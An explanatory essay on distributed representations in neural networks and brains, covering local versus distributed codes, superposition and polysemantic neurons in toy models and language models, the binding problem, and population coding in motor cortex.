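# Distributed representations in brains and artificial neural networks, and the case for studying neurons in combination

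## What does it mean for many neurons to encode one concept?

In a distributed representation, many neurons together encode each concept, and each neuron helps encode many concepts. The idea is old in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence. It matters because anyone who wants to explain what a network does must decide whether to describe its neurons one at a time or in combination. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, disagree about this, partly because they use the same words for different things.

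### Neurons, layers and activation space

In a brain, a neuron is a nerve cell, and its activation is its firing rate, the number of electrical pulses it sends per second. An artificial neuron is much simpler. It multiplies each input number by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function (one common choice turns every negative total into zero). The output is the neuron's activation for that input.

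Artificial neural networks arrange their neurons in layers. Even Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model from Alibaba, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues how the model's replies change when a single neuron's activation is raised or lowered.

The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, give a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. Bau (2024), in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, points out that these axes are all at right angles to each other. Describing a point by these axes means using the neuron basis. More generally, a direction in the space is a weighted combination of neurons, with weights *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and the layer's activation along it is *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + …, where the *a*'s are the neurons' activations. A single neuron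 is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on one axis and 0 on the rest. It differs from other directions because the bending function acts on each neuron separately, which gives a network some reason to line its concepts up with neurons.

Most language models today are transformers, which have two kinds of activation space, the residual stream and the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers carry information between tokens. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations from the residual stream, and each neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector back into the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Each axis of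 an MLP layer's space is therefore a single neuron, while each axis of the residual stream receives contributions from many neurons. A claim about one space may not hold in the other. For example, Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects that the residual stream holds more concepts than it has dimensions and that an MLP layer's space does not.

### Local, distributed and sparse codes

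The standard definitions of local and distributed representations come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter of the book that set out the "parallel distributed processing" view of the mind. A local representation uses one computing element for each thing it represents. Neuroscientists call the extreme case a "gnostic cell", a neuron that fires only for something as specific as one's grandmother. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each thing, and each element helps to represent many things.

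Both halves of that definition matter. In a later *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton shortened it to a many-to-many relationship between two kinds of representation, such as concepts and neurons. He compared calling a representation "distributed" to calling an object "moving", presumably because both words describe something only relative to a reference. A code is distributed relative to some list of concepts, and the same code can be local relative to a different list.

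Representations can be distributed even though brains have specialised regions. Hinton and colleagues expected the shared patterns to occur inside these regions, and called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

Sparse codes lie between the extremes, with each item activating only a few of the available neurons. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on how such codes relate to superposition, uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe with four colours and four shapes. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A sparse code can use eight, one per colour and one per shape, so a green square activates two. A dense code needs only four, because four on/off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, but a later neuron usually can't pick out everything green using a weighted sum of those four.

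Olah doubts that these codes belong on a single spectrum. The eight-neuron code saves neurons by splitting objects into reusable parts, while the four-neuron code represents unrelated whole objects with overlapping sets of neurons, and the two methods have different drawbacks. A network can also mix them. In one of the examples, two neurons firing together represent "green", though neither represents it alone.

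### A code with three neurons

A smaller case shows most of what matters. Three on/off neurons, A, B and C, encode three concepts:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| boat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A is on, the concept could be dog or car. If A is off, it could be boat or nothing. (Without the "nothing" row, A being off would be enough to identify the boat.) B and C are just as ambiguous on their own, but any two of the three neurons are enough to identify the concept. For example, A and B are both on only for dog, and A is on with B off only for car. The third neuron adds no information, so the network could lose any one of them and still tell the concepts apart.

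Hinton and colleagues describe each neuron as standing for a set of items. Neurons that are active together represent the item their sets have in common. For example, if neuron A stands for {dog, car} and neuron B for {dog, boat}, activity in both represents the dog, the only item in both sets.

The three concepts are points in activation space, and the direction that weights A and B by 1 and C by −1 separates the dog from the other two. The sum A + B − C is 2 for a dog and 0 for a car or a boat, so a later neuron could detect dogs with a simple threshold. But the code can't distinguish pairs of concepts. If a dog and a car are in view at once and each turns on its own neurons, all three neurons are on, and the same happens for a dog with a boat or a car with a boat. A local code, with one neuron per concept, could tell these pairs apart.

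The same three neurons can also be described by properties that the objects share. Dogs and cars are found on land, dogs and boats have no wheels, and cars and boats are vehicles. Relative to the concepts "on land", "no wheels" and "vehicle", the code is perfectly local, with one neuron for each. Someone who had only the words dog, car and boat would report that the neurons had muddled meanings, even though each one encodes a single property.

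### Spread, sharing and interaction

Discussions of distributed codes often conflate three claims: that a concept is spread over many neurons (spread), that a neuron serves many concepts (sharing), and that the effects of neurons do not simply add up (interaction). The 1986 definition includes spread and sharing but neither requires nor excludes interaction. Each claim makes a network harder to explain in a different way.

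A concept is hard to locate when many neurons encode it. No single neuron stores "dog" on its own, and ablating one (switching it off to see what changes) may do very little. Each neuron can still be easy to interpret, though. If ten neurons all fired for dogs and nothing else, the concept would be spread across them, but none of them would also encode another concept. Something similar seems to happen with facts in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An explanation of the fact is therefore long, but a person can read it.

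A neuron that helps encode several concepts is hard to label. Any single label is incomplete, the neuron's activation is ambiguous by itself, and removing the neuron affects concepts the researcher didn't intend to change. Hinton and colleagues saw this effect of removal in a small simulation. They trained a network to connect 20 words, each a string of letters, with 20 invented meanings through 20 middle neurons, each involved in many words. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle neuron typically raised the error rate slightly for several words instead of making the network fail on one. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word.

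Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron qualifies can depend on what one counts as a single concept. The wheelless dogs and boats above are an example. Polysemanticity can result from superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are neurons, but *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways it can arise without superposition. The three-neuron code is one such case, because it stores only three concepts.

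Several concepts can share one neuron without any of them being spread over many neurons, but only if the network doesn't need to tell them apart. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" in two unrelated cases: when the text is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. If no other neuron contributed, both facts would be encoded in that one neuron. Other neurons probably help, so this is only an approximation.

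Interaction is trouble of another sort, because it survives even perfect labels. Suppose a researcher measures how much some output changes when neuron *i* goes off, when neuron *j* goes off, and when both do. The interaction between them is the joint change minus the two separate ones:

*I*(*i*, *j*) = Δ(*i* and *j*) − Δ(*i*) − Δ(*j*)

If the combined effect of every group of neurons equals the sum of their individual effects, researchers can predict the effect of any combination from a table of single-neuron effects. Otherwise, they have to test combinations, and the number of these grows quickly. Twelve neurons have 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets.

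Hinton and colleagues give an example in which every neuron has an obvious meaning, but adding up the neurons' separate effects still doesn't give the right answer. Each neuron stands for one letter in one position, and the network has to classify strings as English words or non-words. *Wig* and *leg* are words, but *weg* and *lig* are not. Since all four end in *g*, the answer depends on the neurons for *w*, *l*, *i* and *e*. Each of these letters appears in one word and one non-word, so no letter predicts the answer on its own. A weighted sum would work only if *w* + *i* and *l* + *e* each came to more than some threshold, while *w* + *e* and *l* + *i* each came to no more than it. This is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total. If neurons for the letter pairs *wi* and *le* are added, a weighted sum is enough. An interaction between neurons in one layer can therefore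 be represented by a single neuron in the next.

Whether effects add also depends on where one measures them. In the earlier dog detector example, when a dog is in view, switching off either A or B lowers the sum A + B − C from 2 to 1, and switching off both lowers it to 0, so the effects on the sum add exactly. But if the detector fires only when the sum is above 1, switching off either neuron stops the detector from firing, and switching off both has no further effect, so A and B interact in their effect on the detector's output.

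The opposite combination, spread without much interaction, occurs in real language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of twelve MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each, measuring the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. On questions about capital cities, switching off all twelve neurons cut this preference by 27%, and the sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the effects of the subsets almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is limited evidence about concepts, because the neurons' activations hardly varied from one question to the next, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city. A second task used questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with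 those from a one-step question, which in most cases moved the answer back to the intermediate step. The sum of individual effects was a less accurate predictor here, with a typical *R*² between 0.84 and 0.90 in three models, and groups tended to have somewhat less effect than the sum of their members' effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the threshold Yavuz had set. However, the selection method may have understated interaction, because Yavuz ranked neurons by their individual effects, measured or estimated, and could easily have left out neurons that matter only in combination with others.

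### Neuron, direction or interacting group?

What an explanation should describe depends on which of the claims hold, and how strongly. If concepts rarely share neurons, a list of labelled neurons can explain a network even when every concept is spread over dozens of them. If sharing is common but the neurons' effects add, directions look better, because a direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations and can identify a concept even when each neuron alone is ambiguous. If the effects interact strongly, neither a list of neurons nor a list of directions is enough, and the explanation would have to describe what groups of neurons or directions do together that they do not do separately.

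Researchers have not agreed on what it means for many neurons to encode one concept. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), even the field's basic term, "feature", can mean a neuron, a direction or an element of a learned dictionary, and this ambiguity reflects a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis built on the wrong units is bound to fail. For several years, most researchers assumed that concepts are shared across neurons and worked with directions. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) proposed using groups of neurons that fire together. Each group is still a weighted sum, however, so it captures how a concept is spread across neurons but not how those neurons interact.

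In 2026, Cammarata challenged the assumption that neurons are shared between concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one large language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. If that is right, much of the case for analyzing networks in a basis other than neurons no longer holds. But neurons with one job each could still interact, as the letter neurons did in the *wig* and *leg* example.

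## Why would a network spread a concept over many neurons?

Sharing neurons between concepts can let a network represent more of them, represent them more precisely, and apply what it learns about one to others like it. The gains in number and precision require that only a few of the concepts occur at once, because shared neurons make concepts hard to tell apart when many occur together.

### More patterns than neurons

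In a local code, 20 on/off neurons can represent 20 concepts. If each concept is instead a pattern of five active neurons, the same 20 neurons can form 15,504 patterns, because there are that many ways to choose five neurons from 20. If any number of neurons can be active, there are 2²⁰ patterns, just over a million.

Hinton and colleagues explain the difference by how much information each neuron carries. An on/off neuron carries at most 1 bit, and only if it is active half the time. In a local code for 20 equally common concepts, each neuron is active 5% of the time and carries about 0.29 bits. If five of the 20 neurons are active at any moment, each is active 25% of the time and carries about 0.81 bits.

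The number of patterns is only an upper limit on the number of useful concepts. A later neuron can detect any one five-neuron pattern by adding up the activations of its five neurons and firing if the total is above 4, because every other pattern shares at most four of them. But the detector misses the pattern if even one of the five fails to fire.

The count also assumes that concepts occur one at a time. Olah shows that if 20 concepts can occur in any combination, the 2²⁰ possible combinations use up every state of 20 on/off neurons. If only one concept occurs at a time, each of those states could stand for a different concept. Most real cases are presumably somewhere in between.

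A calculation by Hinton and colleagues shows how much the condition matters. They chose a task that seems to call for a local code, linking words to meanings that have nothing to do with their spelling. Each neuron in a middle layer responds to a set of *w* words, and each word activates *u* of these neurons. A meaning is a set of small elements, and any given element belongs to a fraction *p* of all words. Each middle neuron sends input to every element that occurs in the meaning of any of its words, and an element turns on only if all *u* active neurons send it input. The right elements therefore always turn on. A wrong element turns on by chance with probability

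*f* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w*−1))^*u*

If each middle-layer neuron responds to 80 words and each word activates 40 of these neurons, the layer needs only half as many neurons as there are words. The chance *f* that a wrong element turns on is then about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ if each element belongs to 1% of words, but about 0.99 if each belongs to 10%.

### Broad fields are more accurate than narrow ones

Distributed codes can also be more precise. Suppose neurons have to encode the position of a dot on a square screen. Each neuron has a receptive field, the region in which a dot activates it. Hinton and colleagues proved that large, overlapping fields encode the dot's position more accurately than small ones, and called the method coarse coding.

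A local code, by comparison, divides the screen into small zones that don't overlap and gives each zone its own neuron. With 100 neurons the grid is 10 by 10, so a dot moving straight across the screen passes through ten distinguishable positions. If a stimulus varies along *k* dimensions, the number of distinguishable positions along each dimension is proportional to the *k*th root of the number of neurons. In a six-dimensional space, a million neurons give only ten positions per dimension, and doubling the accuracy takes 64 times as many neurons.

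Suppose *n* neurons have fields that are circles of radius *r* with randomly placed centres. Accuracy means the number of different activity patterns that occur as the dot moves a fixed distance along a line.

The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle, because one neuron turns on or off. The line cuts twice through the edge of every circle whose centre is within *r* of it. These centres lie in a strip of width 2*r* around the line, so their number is proportional to both *n* and *r*. The accuracy *a* is therefore proportional to *nr*.

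In *k* dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions, so its volume grows as *r*^(*k*−1). This gives the general result:

*a* ∝ *n r*^(*k*−1)

Suppose 100 neurons have circular receptive fields of radius 0.1 on a screen one unit wide. Ignoring edge effects, a straight line across the screen passes through about 20 circles, and the pattern of active neurons changes about 40 times along it. Doubling the radius to 0.2 raises the number of changes to about 80. The benefit is larger in more dimensions. Hinton and colleagues count six dimensions for a short edge in three-dimensional space, and in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. In one dimension, the radius doesn't affect accuracy, so broad fields have no advantage.

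When neurons have broader fields, the combination of active neurons locates the dot more precisely, even though each neuron alone locates it less precisely. This is because a neuron's activity changes only when the dot crosses the border of its field, and larger fields have longer borders. The derivation assumes that neurons switch on and off reliably at these borders, and that there are enough fields that the dot rarely enters and leaves one without crossing the border of another.

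It also assumes a single dot. If several dots fall within the same field, the neuron's activity is the same as for one. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that the fields should be about as wide as the distance between stimuli present at the same time. If stimuli are so common that the neurons of a local code would be active about half the time, coarse coding can only be worse than the local code.

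A second limit on how broad the fields can usefully be is that nearby positions activate similar sets of neurons, and so tend to have similar effects on later neurons. This helps if the right response to a position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours, which is usually true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, but it is harmful when neighbouring positions need opposite responses.

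### Learning about similar concepts together

A distributed code also helps a network generalize, because similar patterns tend to have similar effects. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network generalizes in the same way automatically if the patterns for the two apes share neurons, because learning about chimpanzees changes the connections from all the active neurons, including the shared ones.

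Suppose that each ape activates ten neurons, six that all apes share and four of its own. To learn that chimpanzees like onions, the network raises the weight from each of the chimpanzee's ten neurons to an output neuron for "likes onions" by 0.1. The output for a chimpanzee is now 1, and the output for a gorilla is 0.6, although the network has not been trained on any facts about gorillas. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, and trains on all three facts in small steps until each output is right, the output for a gorilla settles at about 0.27. Most of the output for a chimpanzee now comes from the four neurons that only chimpanzees activate.

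A local code needs an extra mechanism to apply what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas, because the chimpanzee neuron and the gorilla neuron have separate connections. One option is to let activity spread from each neuron to the neurons for similar concepts. Hinton and colleagues point out that this blurs the difference between local and distributed codes, since activating one concept then turns on many neurons.

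Carry-over between unrelated concepts is an error. Two five-neuron patterns picked at random from 20 neurons share 1.25 neurons on average, so about a quarter of what a network learns about one concept would carry over to an unrelated one. Patterns at right angles would prevent this, but they would also prevent useful generalisation, and 20 neurons have room for only 20 of them. Olah argues that the generalisation and large capacity people often credit to distributed codes come from competing strategies, with reusable parts allowing generalisation and overlapping patterns for unrelated things adding capacity.

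Shared neurons also make it easier to add a concept. In a local code, a new concept needs a spare neuron that already has suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculate that if a million neurons each connect to 10,000 others at random, the chance that any of them connects to all six neurons in a particular set is one in a million. In a distributed code, small changes to many existing connections can create a new pattern.

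Their 20-word network showed another effect of sharing. Adding noise to all the connections of its middle neurons cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. They then retrained it without a few of the words, and it got much better at those words too, even though the pairings of words and meanings were random. Every connection helped encode every word, so retraining on some words removed noise that had also affected the others.

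### Storing more features than dimensions

*Math for AI safety*, a 2026 invitation to mathematicians, asks how a network with only thousands of dimensions per layer can represent what seem to be millions of concepts. The best-known answer is superposition, in which the network stores concepts as slightly overlapping directions and works despite the errors this causes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out when this happens. They could choose the concepts in these networks, whereas nobody has a list of the concepts in a real one.

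The input to the toy model is a list of *n* numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, called features. Each stands for how strongly some concept is present. The network compresses them into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the original list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The matrix *W* assigns each feature an arrow in the *m*-dimensional space, and *h* is the sum of these arrows, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature back, the network computes how far *h* extends along that feature's arrow, adds a constant *b* called the bias, and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the arrows and biases to minimise the squared differences between *x* and *x*′, weighted by each feature's importance.

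Elhage and colleagues varied the number of features and dimensions, the importance of the features, and above all their sparsity, which is the probability that a feature is zero. Nonzero features took random values between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to store five features of different importance. When features were never zero, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

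*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example of two features sharing one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The network represents them in opposite directions, so *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and reads the first as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). This is correct unless both features are on, when they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. The average squared error is 2*p*², compared with *p* if the network stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other. If each feature is on 5% of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Without the ReLU, the best readout recovers only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

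Sharing neurons among features therefore helps a network when the features are rare, and the switch to sharing can be abrupt. In a model with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. They found fairly sharp boundaries between ignoring the second feature, storing both in superposition, and giving the dimension to the second alone. A network can drop some features even when all are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, where a network drops some features and lets the rest overlap, from full representation, where it stores all of them.

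One can measure a feature's share of the space by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the sum of all the arrows' squared overlaps with its direction, including its own. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a whole dimension. Each of two features pointing in opposite directions gets half, and each of five features arranged in a pentagon gets two-fifths. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, *Spectral Superposition* (2026) found that these shares add up to roughly the number of dimensions, which means the networks left almost no space unused.

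### The pentagon, worked through

If five arrows of length 1 point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.309. Arrows that are not neighbours are 144° apart and have an overlap of −0.809. A bound given by Shi and colleagues implies that no five arrows of this length in a plane can have less total squared overlap.

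If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, the five readings before the bias are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves false readings of 0.309 for features 2 and 5. A bias of −0.309 removes those too:

| Features that are on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
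| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature on, the network identifies it correctly but underestimates its value. Making the arrows about 20% longer and using a bias of −0.447 brings the output to exactly 1. Elhage and colleagues saw this kind of adjustment in their trained networks, which used a slightly negative bias and changed the length of the arrows to compensate.

Two neighbouring features cause no trouble, but when features 1 and 3 are present, the network misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. Longer arrows don't help, because arrows 1 and 3 add up to an arrow that points exactly along arrow 2, with 0.618 of its length. The compressed state is the same as if feature 2 alone had a value of 0.618, so no readout, however complicated, could tell the two cases apart.

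How much this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the others, inputs with exactly one feature on are (1 − *p*)/*p* times as common as inputs with exactly two non-neighbouring features on. This ratio is 19 to 1 when features are on 5% of the time, but it falls to 1 to 1 when they are on half the time, which makes the pentagon a poor code in that case.

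In spaces with many dimensions, the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each overlap can be much smaller than the 0.309 found in two dimensions. But small overlaps still add up when many features are on. Shi and colleagues studied networks that read every feature with one fixed weighted sum and must stay within a set error for every allowed combination of features. They report that the number of dimensions needed grows almost with the square of the number of features on at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A network can therefore add many rare features with few extra dimensions, as long as few features are on at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

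### Which features belong together?

The three-neuron code for dog, car and boat also fails on pairs, but for a different reason. Any two of the concepts give (1,1,1), because an on/off neuron has the same output whether one or two concepts activate it. If the activations could add up instead, a dog and a car would give (2,1,1). The dog detector A + B − C would output 2, the car detector A + C − B would also output 2, and the boat detector B + C − A would output 0. Three neurons have enough dimensions for three concepts, so graded activations solve the problem. The pentagon's activations are already graded, but it fails because five features share two dimensions.

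A network can represent which features are present and still may not represent which of them belong to the same object. This is called the binding problem. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, give the example of a red triangle beside a blue square. If separate neurons represent colours and shapes, the same four neurons are active for this scene and for a red square beside a blue triangle. The problem can also arise with position. A network could locate a dot with few neurons by using one group for its horizontal position and another for its vertical position, but with two dots, the active neurons wouldn't show which horizontal position went with which vertical one.

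One proposed solution uses timing. The neurons for "red" and "triangle" fire together, and those for "blue" and "square" fire together at a different moment. Another uses neurons that respond to combinations, such as red triangles. O'Reilly and Busby show that this doesn't require a neuron for every possible combination, contrary to the usual objection. With three colours and three shapes, they add one neuron to the six for individual colours and shapes. It responds to red circles, green squares and blue triangles, which is enough to distinguish any two objects that differ in both colour and shape from the same two with their colours swapped. For example, it is on for a red square with a blue triangle and off for a red triangle with a blue square.

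O'Reilly and Busby trained a network to answer questions about the identity, location and relative position of two objects. It had 200 neurons in its middle layer and 62,400 possible inputs, and many of the neurons came to respond to combinations of object, location and relationship. After training on about a quarter of the inputs, the network was right about 95% of the time on familiar objects in new places. This is good evidence that distributed codes can handle some binding. However, O'Reilly and Busby don't think such neurons are enough to explain binding in the brain, and they expect attention to help by selecting one object at a time.

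### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A linear code with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as in the three-neuron code.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features, represented as arrows, and two neurons. At first each feature has its own neuron. Turning both arrows by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the arrows stay at right angles, so a later layer can still recover both features perfectly. Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons that respond to several things, whether or not there are more concepts than neurons. Shi and colleagues also describe another cause, which other researchers found in small networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random weights at the start of training can by chance favour the same neuron for several features,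 and training can then preserve this arrangement even though there are enough neurons to separate them.

The basic toy model can't show much about neurons, because its compressed layer has no activation function to make features tend to line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second model, with ten features and five neurons, and added a ReLU to that layer. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the best one. When features were on at least half the time, each neuron encoded a single feature. When features were on at most 4% of the time, each was encoded by a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so training had produced the same kind of combinatorial code that gives 20 neurons 15,504 patterns.

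Superposition can also explain why the concepts that share a neuron often seem unrelated. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together, the networks tended to put their arrows at right angles, or side by side if there wasn't room. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite arrows, the arrangement in which they interfere least. Sharing neurons between similar concepts, such as two apes, helps a network generalise, but to save space it does better to share them between concepts that rarely occur together.

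Storing features is easier than computing with them. In a third model, Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which takes two neurons per feature if none are shared. When features were common, each neuron responded to only one. As features became rarer, more neurons responded to several, some of them strongly to one main feature and weakly to others. When each feature was present only 0.1% of the time, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

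Such results can easily mislead, as later experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues show. One team trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features, and took the network's low error as a sign that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. A second team traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the target outputs. When they removed the mixing, the advantage vanished. A third team trained a network on the corrected task. With squared error as the penalty, the network handled only half of the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature was spread over five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. Whether training produces a distributed code can therefore depend on how it penalises errors, as well as on how rare the features are.

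These experiments show what networks can do under conditions the researchers chose, usually with independent features and a simple task. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks, but they pointed out that some observations fit. For example, the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have more polysemantic neurons and probably detect rarer things. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the toy model's map of when superposition occurs as a conceptual guide, not a theorem about every layer of every model, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition. Researchers disagree about how much large language models rely on superposition, partly because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,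 found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the directions found by sparse autoencoders, networks designed to undo superposition.

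## What do recordings from brains show?

Many neurons in the motor and association areas of the cortex respond to several things at once, and researchers can often get information from a population that they can't get from any single neuron. Other neurons respond to little besides one person or one decision. How mixed a neuron's responses appear depends on the brain area, what the animal has learned, and what the experimenters chose to vary.

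### The neuron doctrine and its difficulties

The neuron doctrine began as a claim about anatomy. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, recounts the dispute between Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal. Golgi thought the cortex was one continuous web, while Cajal's drawings of stained tissue supported the view that it consists of separate cells in contact with each other. Most biologists had accepted Cajal's view by 1906, when the two men shared a Nobel Prize.

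A stronger doctrine is that single neurons are also the units of function. On this view, each neuron has a receptive field, in the broad sense of the feature of the world that activates it, and researchers can explain a brain area by finding each neuron's feature. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) credits this approach with a huge expansion of knowledge, including the discovery that some areas are organised in columns. The approach also led researchers to expect that any population would divide into types of specialised cells.

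In 1972 Horace Barlow turned the doctrine into a theory of perception. He speculated that higher sensory areas are organized to describe the input fully using "activity in as few neurons as possible" (quoted by Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*). His proposal is a sparse code rather than a local code with one neuron per object, because a handful of neurons could be active together, each carrying a lot of information.

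Outside the sensory areas, researchers had difficulty matching each neuron to a single feature. Vaccari and colleagues explain that neurons in motor cortex were tuned both to high-level properties of a movement, such as its path and speed, and to low-level ones, such as muscle force. The correlations between a neuron's activity and the movement also changed over time. In association cortex, which combines information from several senses with the animal's goals, many neurons responded to mixtures of variables. Researchers often handled this by presenting the rare "pure" neurons, which responded to only one variable, as typical.

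Even in early visual cortex, colour and form may be less separate than they first seemed. Influential studies placed them in different patches of tissue, which would imply that neurons selective for colour tend not to be selective for orientation. Later recordings, reviewed by Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014) in *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, found no correlation between the two kinds of selectivity. Rentzeperis and colleagues argue that the focus on single neurons hid the role of weak preferences, which can have a strong effect when many neurons share them.

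### The population vector

Recordings made during reaching movements gave neuroscientists a clear example of a population code. In the original experiments, which *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes, a monkey moved a handle from the centre of a table to one of eight lights arranged in a circle. About 75% of the motor cortex cells active during the movements changed their firing rate in an orderly way with direction. Each fired fastest for one preferred direction, and its rate fell gradually as the movement turned away from that direction.

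A cosine describes this tuning well. In the form given by *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction*, a neuron with preferred direction *θ*ₚ responds to a movement in direction *θ* with the rate

*f*(*θ*) = *b* + *k* cos(*θ* − *θ*ₚ)

where *b* is its average rate and *k* is the extra firing at the preferred direction. The tuning is broad. For a movement 60° away from the preferred direction, the neuron still shows half of its maximum increase.

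To estimate the direction of a movement, one gives each neuron an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the neuron's rate minus its average, and a negative value reverses it. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

*P* = (*f*₁ − *b*₁)*C*₁ + (*f*₂ − *b*₂)*C*₂ + …

Here each *C* is an arrow of length 1 in a neuron's preferred direction. Suppose that four neurons prefer 0° (right), 90° (up), 180° (left) and 270° (down), and that each has an average rate of 20 spikes per second and a *k* of 10. For movements at +30° and −30°, they contribute the following:

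| Preferred direction | Rate at +30° | Arrow at +30° | Rate at −30° | Arrow at −30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 right | 28.7 | 8.7 right |
| 90° | 25 | 5 up | 15 | 5 down |
| 180° | 11.3 | 8.7 right | 11.3 | 8.7 right |
| 270° | 15 | 5 up | 25 | 5 down |

At +30° the arrows add up to 17.3 right and 10 up, which points at 30°. At −30° they add up to 17.3 right and 10 down. The neuron that prefers 0° fires at the same rate in both cases, so its rate alone can't distinguish them. The same is true of any neuron with cosine tuning when two directions are equally far on either side of its preferred one.

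If firing rates were exact, the neurons preferring 0° and 90° would be enough to recover the direction. Real rates vary from one trial to the next, and summing over more neurons reduces the error. The population vector also requires preferred directions that are evenly spread. Without the neuron that prefers 270°, the arrows for a +30° movement add up to 17.3 right and 5 up, which points at 16°. A decoder that gave double weight to the neuron that prefers 90° would still get 30°, so the remaining neurons contain the information needed to recover the direction even when the population vector is wrong.

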